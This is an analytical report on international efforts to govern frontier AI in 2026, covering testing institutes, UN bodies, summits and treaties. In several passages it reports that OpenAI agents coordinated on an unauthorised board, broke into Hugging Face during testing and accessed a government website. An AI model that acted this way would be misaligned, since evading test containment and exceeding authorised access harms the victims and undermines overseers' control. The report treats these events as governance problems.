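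Like the IPCC, the report assesses the evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so governments can accept its findings without acting on them. Even so, the United States, which had backed the first edition, did not back the second, while China did. The UN now has its own scientific panel.

The report avoids the main weakness of the IPCC model, slow publication, because a new edition appeared after about a year, with shorter updates in between. It is therefore a fair test of the hope that agreement on the science will lead to agreement on limits. So far it has given negotiators a common vocabulary, but no government has used it to propose a threshold that others then adopted.

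### Tests that changed a release

As of late November 2026, no joint result from the network is known to have changed a law or stopped a release. Individual institutes have had smaller successes. In 2025 the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day. The company had strong reasons to do so, since the repair took little work and the flaws endangered its own customers.

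Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had American officials, the British institute and several private testers attack its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. On 12 June the US government, acting alone, ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it believed officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, but said testers had found no method that worked broadly.

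The US export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted them on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

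So a government can stop a release at a few hours' notice without any agreed threshold. Britain had helped to test Fable 5, but the US government issued the order alone and treated British users as part of the risk. A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November would make American testing compulsory, though only under national law. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access before release, usually for 30 days, and generally follow its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

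There is better evidence that tests change what governments believe. In April 2026 the British institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Britain's technology secretary then said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In October Britain and Canada agreed to develop compatible AI security standards and explore coordinated evaluations, as The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) reported. Agreements like this are the most likely route from shared tests to shared rules, though this one is between two allies that have no leading developer to restrain.

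### Better evidence, the same rival

The two-developer example shows how much changed beliefs can affect the decision to race. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the danger is middling and a 70 per cent chance that it is small. A then expects a lone racer to cause a loss of 0.8 points (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.5). A gains 1 point by racing, so it races even if B is careful.

After a joint test, A believes the chance of a middling danger is 90 per cent. The expected loss rises to 1.4 points, and A would rather be careful if B is. The test has settled their disagreement about the danger, but A still doesn't know what B is building. A would lose half a point by being careful while B raced, so it will hold back only if it thinks the chance that B is careful is above five in nine, or about 56 per cent.

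If tests proved that the danger was great, a government would need no assurance about its rivals, and shared science might be enough by itself to produce common rules. The evidence so far is much less conclusive, and leaders who accept it can still fear their rivals more than they fear AI.

An institute could provide some assurance if it tested both rivals' unreleased systems, knew that neither rival was hiding a better one, and produced results that both sides trusted. China is outside the network, and the White House made even Britain wait. The American official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. As models get better at finding security flaws, governments have more reason to test them but also more reason to keep them from foreign testers.

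## Can the United Nations set obligations for AI?

China is not in the network of testing institutes, but it belongs to the United Nations, as do the United States and almost every country without a frontier AI developer. What the UN can require of its members depends on which of its bodies is acting.

Each of the General Assembly's 193 members has one vote. The Assembly can settle the UN's own affairs, such as its budget, and create new bodies. Its other resolutions are recommendations, which states may ignore. It can also approve the text of a treaty, as it did with a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, but states must still ratify it.

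The Security Council has much stronger formal powers. In the UN Charter, the UN's founding treaty, all members agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. Once the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force. It has also used this power to make general rules. In April 2004, seven months after President George W. Bush proposed such a measure at the UN, the Council required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. In theory, it could require governments to license large AI training runs in the same way. But a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto it. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers, can therefore each block any rule they dislike.

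If the United States and China agreed on a limit, the Security Council would be more useful. A treaty between them would bind no other country, and a worldwide treaty could take years to ratify. The Council could extend the limit to every other state in one vote, provided that neither Russia, Britain nor France vetoed it.

A UN panel of experts has no authority over states. It can publish its findings, but it cannot make a government respond or a company hand over data.

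### Two resolutions and a compact

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States led it, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. Members agreed to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and urged each other not to use systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a second resolution, led by China and co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure. In a speech to the Seoul summit, printed in the Daily Tribune's *AI rules, safety, guardrails needed* (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments to support both efforts.

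The rivals could easily support each other's resolutions because neither required them to give anything up. Both texts left out military AI, and neither limited the development of frontier systems.

Guterres had also appointed 39 experts to a temporary advisory body in 2023. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they found that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. They argued that rules had to cover the whole world to prevent arms races and a "race to the bottom" on safety. They proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on standards, a training network, a fund, a framework for data and a small UN office. They did not yet recommend an international AI agency, but thought states might need a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious.

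In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, promising to set up the panel and the dialogue. Guterres later said that the compact and the broader pact it belongs to "gave us the mandate", according to a United Nations press release. The two agreements let the UN hold meetings and commission science, but did not oblige any government to change how it treats AI developers.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

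The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that must inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual two-day meeting for governments and others with an interest in AI. Both bodies deal only with civilian uses of AI. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, noted that most of the UN's many forums on AI governance had started within the previous two years.

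In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres called the panel's creation one of "two decisive steps". But when the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, the United States voted against. It had led the Assembly's first AI resolution two years earlier, but now opposed even a purely advisory body.

In June 2026, the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, by itself or in the hands of malicious users. It said the technology was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe. The panel has also begun to publish short thematic briefs, including one in November that stressed the value of testing models in local languages. Panel member Vukosi Marivate said that models performed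 worse, and might be less safe, in many languages, including African ones and Caribbean creoles, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the opening session in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, two UN agencies and the UN's technology envoy provided its secretariat. Guterres said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in AI governance discussions before. Their attendance greatly narrowed the gap in participation that his advisers had found in 2024.

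Camelli and de Mooij had hoped for a firmer result. In the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), they suggested that the Dialogue could produce a global roadmap. One annex would be a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. Costa Rica made a similar but more modest proposal in Geneva. According to a United Nations transcript, it wanted countries to agree on terminology, comparable risk classifications, compatible incident reports and multilingual tests before the next Dialogue, and to work towards accepting each other's audits.

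Costa Rica's plan is realistic because officials could carry out most of it without a treaty. But the Dialogue ended with only a co-chairs' summary, which no government has to follow. The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

### The breach and the leaders' call

OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face four days after the Geneva meeting closed. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack. The breach is a useful test of the hope that a visible accident will bring states together, because nobody could dismiss it as a forecast. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the UN panel described the breach in a brief released just as the General Assembly opened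 in September. The panel had taken about two months, which is very fast for a UN scientific body.

On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal, and the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They did not name OpenAI or Hugging Face. They called for three things:

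1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore an institution able to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

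The first request is weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests, because the leaders addressed it to companies and did not promise laws requiring the testing. They set no capability thresholds and asked UN members only to explore the idea of an institution. Testing before release would also have done little about the July breach, which happened while the agents were being tested. Rules for isolating systems during tests would have been more relevant.

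The first 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, because two were from Finland and one was the Commission's president. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the Commission had signed by the next day. Shortly before the Barbados summit in November, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, put the count at 32 states and the Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. That is about one in six UN members.

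The first list of signatories did not include any of the Security Council's five permanent members. The Hindustan Times noted the absence of the United States, China, Britain and France, and Russia was not on the list either. The appeal still has serious support, since Germany, Canada and Singapore signed it.

Other speeches at the General Assembly made the divisions clearer. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI, while Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future to "paranoia". Argentina promised not to regulate in advance. Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". This fear is reasonable for a country without a frontier developer, since a limit could keep countries that have one permanently ahead. In their call,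 the leaders try to address this fear by asking for wider access to expertise, but they offer no money.

The request for incident reports is the most practical part of the call, because rivals could also learn something about each other from the reports. Suppose that in the middling-danger example A puts the chance that B is careful at 40 per cent, and that the yearly chance of a serious incident is 10 per cent for a careful developer and 40 per cent for a racing one. If B reports honestly and has no serious incident for a year, A's estimate rises to 50 per cent. After a second year without one it reaches 60 per cent, which is high enough for A to choose to be careful.

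If a racing B would hide its incidents, the same silence instead lowers A's estimate, to 37.5 per cent after one quiet year, because a careful and honest B would sometimes have had something to report. Reporting therefore works only if other people can discover what a developer conceals. Victims sometimes can. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. But governments can be slow to tell the public. Australia's prime minister revealed only on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

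### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

The UN Security Council discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes an open debate in September 2025, where members disagreed over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to each country. France, as Council president, convened another meeting on 23 September 2026, the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

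To justify the meeting, France had to connect AI with international peace. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* added that algorithms interacting with each other might one day start a war. Either argument could support a finding that AI threatens peace, which the Council would need before imposing duties on states.

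dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also suggested evaluation methods that keep up with the technology, and common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he asked for international reporting of serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

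Amodei's biological weapons ban is probably the easiest of these for the Council to make binding, because every permanent member has an interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists. The ban alone would add little, since a treaty already forbids states to make these weapons and the 2004 resolution already covers private groups. It would matter if the Council also required governments to make developers test whether their systems can help people make such weapons and block them from doing so. But this would regulate only one use of AI, and developers that complied could still build more capable systems.

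The permanent members disagreed about much less specific matters. The United States told the Council that dialogue must not move towards global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, condemned attempts to form a technological "us-versus-them clique" but wanted technology giants to accept legal regulation, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Russia said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any international dialogue should proceed by consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. So at least two of the five countries with a veto opposed giving up national control over decisions about AI. No Council resolution is known to have followed.

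People can agree that an accident revealed a problem and still disagree about the remedy. Clément Delangue heads Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, but even he did not ask for tighter limits on AI. He told the Council that his company had also defended itself with AI. It had used a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. He wanted better monitoring and disclosure of incidents, but he thought the greatest risk was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

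### Barbados, 23 November 2026

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. In his speech, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Later that day, dpa-AFX reported, he announced a call for states to "begin discussions" on such a framework. Governments could meet this second request, unlike the first, by holding a single meeting.

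The proposed framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of frontier models and cross-border reports of serious incidents. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), Guterres hoped countries would make their assessments comparable rather than all adopt one model. Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. Even if governments met the deadline in full, they would have only voluntary commitments and shared tests.

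Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the closing text as a political appeal by the hosts. It found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, although the organisers had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. Guterres proposed a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the text named no donors.

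Low-income countries need such help. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A country without such a team might not notice that a foreign agent had broken into its systems, so its incident reporting would have large gaps.

Mottley used the example of an AI agent that hacks a bank in Barbados. She thought the laboratory that built the agent should pay, and that purchase contracts should let governments switch off the systems they buy. Barbados could put such terms in its own contracts without the UN's permission, but a country with fewer than 300,000 people has little bargaining power unless other buyers join it.

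Guterres set the one-year deadline but will leave office at the end of December 2026, with eleven of the twelve months remaining. He plans to recommend that his successor pay particular attention to controlling AI, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

### Unity after an accident

Ord recalled how quickly countries' unity over Covid broke down. Four months after the Hugging Face breach, political interest in AI risks had not faded. A dozen more countries had joined the leaders' call, and Britain planned to seek common AI standards as president of the G20 in 2027. Governments did better on this narrow measure than Ord's example would suggest.

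The United States and China had not united in the first place. Governments responded with appeals, a Council meeting, a summit and some national measures. The two countries also agreed to tell each other about certain AI incidents. None of this obliged any country to limit AI development. Companies changed their behaviour sooner, pausing some of their work within weeks.

It is also hard to know how much of the political response the breach caused. Interest in AI was already growing quickly. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 statements in the Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Further incidents occurred in September, and the heads of leading companies were asking for restraint. The leaders who signed the call cited both these industry warnings and the recent security failures.

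The breach was a mild test, since it killed nobody and the direct costs fell mostly on companies. A disaster with many deaths might produce a stronger response, though Covid killed millions and did not keep countries united. The breach still counts against Ord's simpler expectation that leaders will accept limits once the danger is plain. Trump knew about the July attack when he told the Assembly in September that he would not stifle AI.

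### What the nuclear agency's powers rest on

French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot told the Security Council that countries had to regulate AI "just as with the atom back then", according to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*. The AI leaders called for an institution that would set standards and enable verification. It would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which OpenAI's founders suggested as a model in 2023.

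The early history of nuclear control is discouraging. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to control atomic energy. The United States offered to give up its bombs once an inspection system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first, and the two never agreed. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the first bombs. Most countries had no general duty to accept its inspectors until the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

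The agency's authority comes from several agreements, and states would need an equivalent of each for AI.

| What the agency needs | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A founding treaty | The agency's statute, in force since 1957 | None |
| A duty to admit inspectors | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus an agreement with each country | None |
| Something to measure | Uranium and plutonium | Possibly chips and training runs, with no agreed limit |
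| A benefit for those who accept inspection | Help with civilian nuclear technology | A proposed fund without named donors |
| A response to violations | A report to the Security Council | None agreed |

Inspectors also depend on a country's continued consent. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, lets them visit more places at short notice, but only in countries that accept it. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and the agency could not force Iran to resume.

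The Security Council is supposed to deal with countries that break the rules, but its members may disagree even when they have plenty of evidence. In a United Nations transcript, Britain cites more than 60 agency reports over six years on Iran's nuclear programme. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany used a special procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran. According to the UN's summary of a later Council session, *10168th Meeting (PM)*, the UN Secretariat considers the sanctions back in force since September 2025. Russia and China maintain that the procedure never took effect. This dispute was about the Council's own rules, so better inspection would not have settled it.

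The nuclear model has a more serious weakness for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons, and requires its other members to accept inspections to verify that they are not making any. The five nuclear powers open some civilian sites voluntarily. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect countries such as Kenya and Norway while exempting the United States and China, where most frontier development happens. To limit frontier AI, the agency would need access to the most powerful states first, and the nuclear agency has never had that access.

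The UN Security Council can sometimes impose inspections on a country that doesn't want them, as it did on Iraq in 1991 after Iraq lost the Gulf War. It could not do that to a permanent member, which would veto the decision.

An AI agency could begin with less authority. The General Assembly could create it by resolution, as it created the scientific panel, and ask it to develop common tests, collect incident reports and help countries that have no response teams. The countries behind the leaders' call could also sign a treaty among themselves and open their own large data centres to the agency's inspectors. This would give the inspectors practice and might persuade others that they can protect commercial secrets. But the inspectors would still need permission from the US and Chinese governments to visit most of the sites where companies train frontier models.

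## Will states bind themselves by treaty?

The General Assembly could create an AI agency by resolution, but a country would normally have to accept a treaty before it had any obligations to the agency's inspectors. Governments have tried to write binding law on AI in Strasbourg and Geneva. The Council of Europe finished a general convention in Strasbourg in 2024, but it barely touches frontier AI. Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without producing a treaty.

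### Who wrote the Strasbourg convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to its own summary, it began studying the idea of an AI treaty in 2019 and set up a committee to negotiate one in 2022. The EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia, joined the negotiations. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

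Only the Council's members, the EU and the countries that helped write the convention may sign it. China took no part, so it would have to wait until the convention is in force and then receive an invitation approved by every party. The convention was therefore never likely to give the United States and China any assurance about each other.

### One ratification of the five required

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories.

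| Signatories | Names | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council of Europe (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
| Other states (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| European Union | | 15 May 2026 |

The European Parliament had backed ratification by 455 votes to 101, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast, and the EU completed it at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). That counts towards the five ratifications required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. At least four more signatories must ratify, including three member states. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have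 to come from the 15 in the table. As of late November 2026, no further ratification is known and the convention is not in force. Even if four more signatories ratified on 30 November, it would not take effect until 1 March 2027.

The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), meaning that it has the form of binding law but so far works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can claim to support the first binding treaty on AI without changing anything at home. Ratifying is harder because it may require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new national rules. It would also help create the treaty's Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of governments that would interpret the treaty but could not punish anyone. The conference might gradually settle what the treaty's vague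 terms require, which gives governments that prefer them vague a reason to delay ratifying.

Two years is not unusually slow. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime needed the same combination of ratifications and took more than two and a half years to enter into force, from November 2001 to July 2004. The United States ratified it in 2006, but the cybercrime convention helps American police pursue criminals abroad, and the AI convention offers the United States no comparable benefit.

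Another AI treaty may already be in force. The Russian business site Klerk reported that an agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization would take effect on 26 November 2026. China keeps the official text, and 38 states have signed, including Russia. The organisation is to help its members exchange technology, coordinate their national strategies and run joint research projects. The treaty would bind states to cooperate, but none of the tasks Klerk lists would limit what members may build.

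### A company about to train a frontier model

Suppose the convention were in force, the United States had ratified it, and an American company was about to train a model ten times larger than its last one. The convention places duties on governments, so its effect on the company would depend on what the American government had to make the company do. That depends mostly on Article 3 of the treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024), which defines the convention's scope.

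Governments must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, they must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Each government declares whether it will do this by applying the main obligations to these companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and can change its declaration at any time. Norway chose to apply the obligations, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU said it would rely on its own AI Act. The explanatory report allows these other measures to be voluntary and does not require new legislation. The American government could therefore try to count a scheme like the White House accord as one of these measures, but it would have to show that the scheme addressed risks to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

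Research and development is the larger gap. Article 3 excludes work on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore normally not apply when a company trains an unreleased model in its own data centre.

The exception for testing might matter more than it seemed to in 2024. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a lawyer could argue that such a break-in threatens people's privacy. A training run in which agents can reach the internet might count as an activity similar to testing. If the American government accepted this argument, it would have to manage the run's risks but would not have to forbid the run.

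The convention also has a gap for national security. A government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, provided they comply with international law and respect its own democratic institutions. National defence is entirely outside the convention. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers the ordinary uses of a system that also has security uses. A model that a company built only for the army would therefore be exempt, but the rules would still apply to the general sale of a model also offered to the army.

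If none of these exemptions applied and the government had chosen the full obligations, Article 16 would require it to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing risks. These would include, "where appropriate", testing a system before its first use and after any significant change. The government would also have to consider whether "certain uses" of AI called for a moratorium or a ban. The Council of Europe calls such bans "red lines" in its summary, but they differ from the ones that scientists proposed in Beijing because each government decides for itself which uses are unacceptable, and because the article covers uses of AI rather than its capabilities. Under it, a country could ban the use of AI for mass surveillance while companies there went on training models capable of it.

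No article of the convention could stop the company's training run or limit its size. A government could do either under its own law, which the convention permits because it allows stronger protection than it requires, but the government could pass such a law without any treaty.

Enforcement is also light. There are no international inspectors. Each country appoints its own independent oversight body and reports to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. Governments settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and a country can leave with three to four months' notice. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would be much harder to leave.

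Article 25, on the exchange of information, may be the most useful provision for frontier AI. Governments must share what they know about significant risks, including those that have arisen "in research contexts and in relation to the private sector", and the exemption for research does not affect this duty. If the convention had been in force in July 2026, with the United States as a party, other governments could have cited Article 25 when they asked Washington about the Hugging Face breach. Washington could easily have refused by pointing to the words "as appropriate". But no summit declaration contains a duty to share information about incidents during training, and the parties could make this one firmer later because the convention allows them to add agreements on particular problems, much as Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose for their own framework convention.

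### What the negotiators gave up

Some of the treaty's gaps were concessions to secure American participation. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* reports that the United States asked for an exemption for private companies, and that people feared the talks would collapse. As a compromise, states may choose between applying the full obligations to companies and taking other measures. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls this a "get-out clause". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private companies and for national security to limit the treaty's effect. Defence was excluded for a different reason: the Council of Europe's founding statute keeps defence outside its remit, and the drafters copied the wording.

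There is a reasonable case for the compromise. The United States has more frontier developers than any other country, so a strict treaty without it would have regulated very few such developers. Hoxtell also thinks the convention's general principles make it more robust, because they are flexible and not tied to any particular technology. The drafters wrote that they expected governments with weaker initial measures for private firms to develop their approaches over time.

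The other countries weakened the convention to bring in the United States, but so far they have only its signature. The Biden administration signed in its last months, and President Trump has since rejected any international control of AI, so the United States may never join. The effort was not entirely wasted, because some of the other signatories might also have refused stricter terms, and governments that want to do more can follow Norway.

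The Loop takes the convention as a warning that the UN may fail to produce a binding AI treaty. It expects difficulties like those of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021 but has no nuclear-armed members. The comparison fits a treaty that countries without frontier developers might write by themselves. The Strasbourg negotiators instead kept one of the two leading AI powers in the talks until the end, but had to drop most of the provisions that would have affected its companies.

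### Law at home and limits abroad

Some frontier developers already have binding duties under domestic law. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes it as the first comprehensive regulation of AI. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine companies that do not. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Neither law caps the size of a training run, and even a law that did would not be an international limit. A legislature can repeal its own law without consulting other governments, and European law reaches foreign developers mainly through what they offer in Europe. A cap in California would not let Beijing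 check what American companies were building in other states, or let Washington check a laboratory in China. To restrain both sides, each government would need a commitment that the other could not quietly withdraw, and a way to check it. No agreement in force is known to provide these for frontier AI.

### Talks that any country can block

States discuss autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Campaigners want a new protocol on autonomous weapons. The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent because states agreed on it in 1995, before any army had used them widely.

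The convention has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Even if each party had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, there would be only a 28 per cent chance that none objected. In practice, a few military powers have raised most of the objections.

After the group of experts agreed on its guiding principles in 2019, supporters of a treaty wanted to start negotiating but failed to get consensus at the convention's review conference in December 2021. In March 2022, Russia held up the group's formal meetings in a dispute over procedure. In 2023, states asked the experts to work out the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The experts had agreed on those elements by the next review conference, in November 2026.

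In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. It would ban those that operate without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war, and it would regulate all others.

Supporters also turned to the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, and others by 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Support hardly changed even though this call went further than the 2023 resolution, which had mainly asked Guterres to collect governments' views. But the United States, which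 had voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, voted against in 2025. None of these resolutions obliged any state to negotiate.

### Geneva, November 2026

The review conference opened on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to procedure forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings early in the week. The delegates finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

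They agreed that the experts should spend two more years developing an instrument and then recommend whether to make it binding. Guterres's deadline will therefore pass without a treaty or even a mandate to negotiate one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

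Both reactions are fair. The experts may now write an instrument, whereas before they could only discuss what one might contain. But a recommendation to make it binding would also need consensus, so the countries that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028.

### The objections and the replies

In earlier rounds of talks, the United States, Russia and Israel argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Armies must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them, whatever weapon they use. Nobody denies that these rules apply to autonomous weapons. The ICRC replies that the effects of such weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes the rules hard to follow. As A News explains, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A commander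 who doesn't know this can hardly judge whether an attack would be proportionate. The ICRC's argument is more convincing, although it is much stronger for a drone that roams a city for hours than for a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship.

American diplomats also proposed a non-binding code of conduct and argued that autonomy could save civilians by making weapons more accurate. That argument is a good objection to banning every autonomous weapon, but the leading proposals would ban only some. The ICRC would ban unpredictable systems and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots takes a similar view. Under either proposal, an army could keep a system that accurately intercepts missiles.

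Some governments used to say that a treaty was premature because nobody agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. That objection is weaker now that the experts have agreed on the elements of an instrument. Governments still disagree, largely about whether the instrument should be legally binding, and some may have accepted parts of the wording only because it was not yet binding.

Military usefulness probably explains more than any of these arguments. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports concerns about weapons with autonomous functions in the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. An army that expects to gain from such weapons and doubts they will do it much harm is in the small-danger case, where only a penalty would make restraint the better choice. Under a consensus rule, the countries that most need a penalty can veto it. But a government at war may still accept rules. Ukraine was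 among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which drew on a report in The Guardian.

### A ban without inspectors

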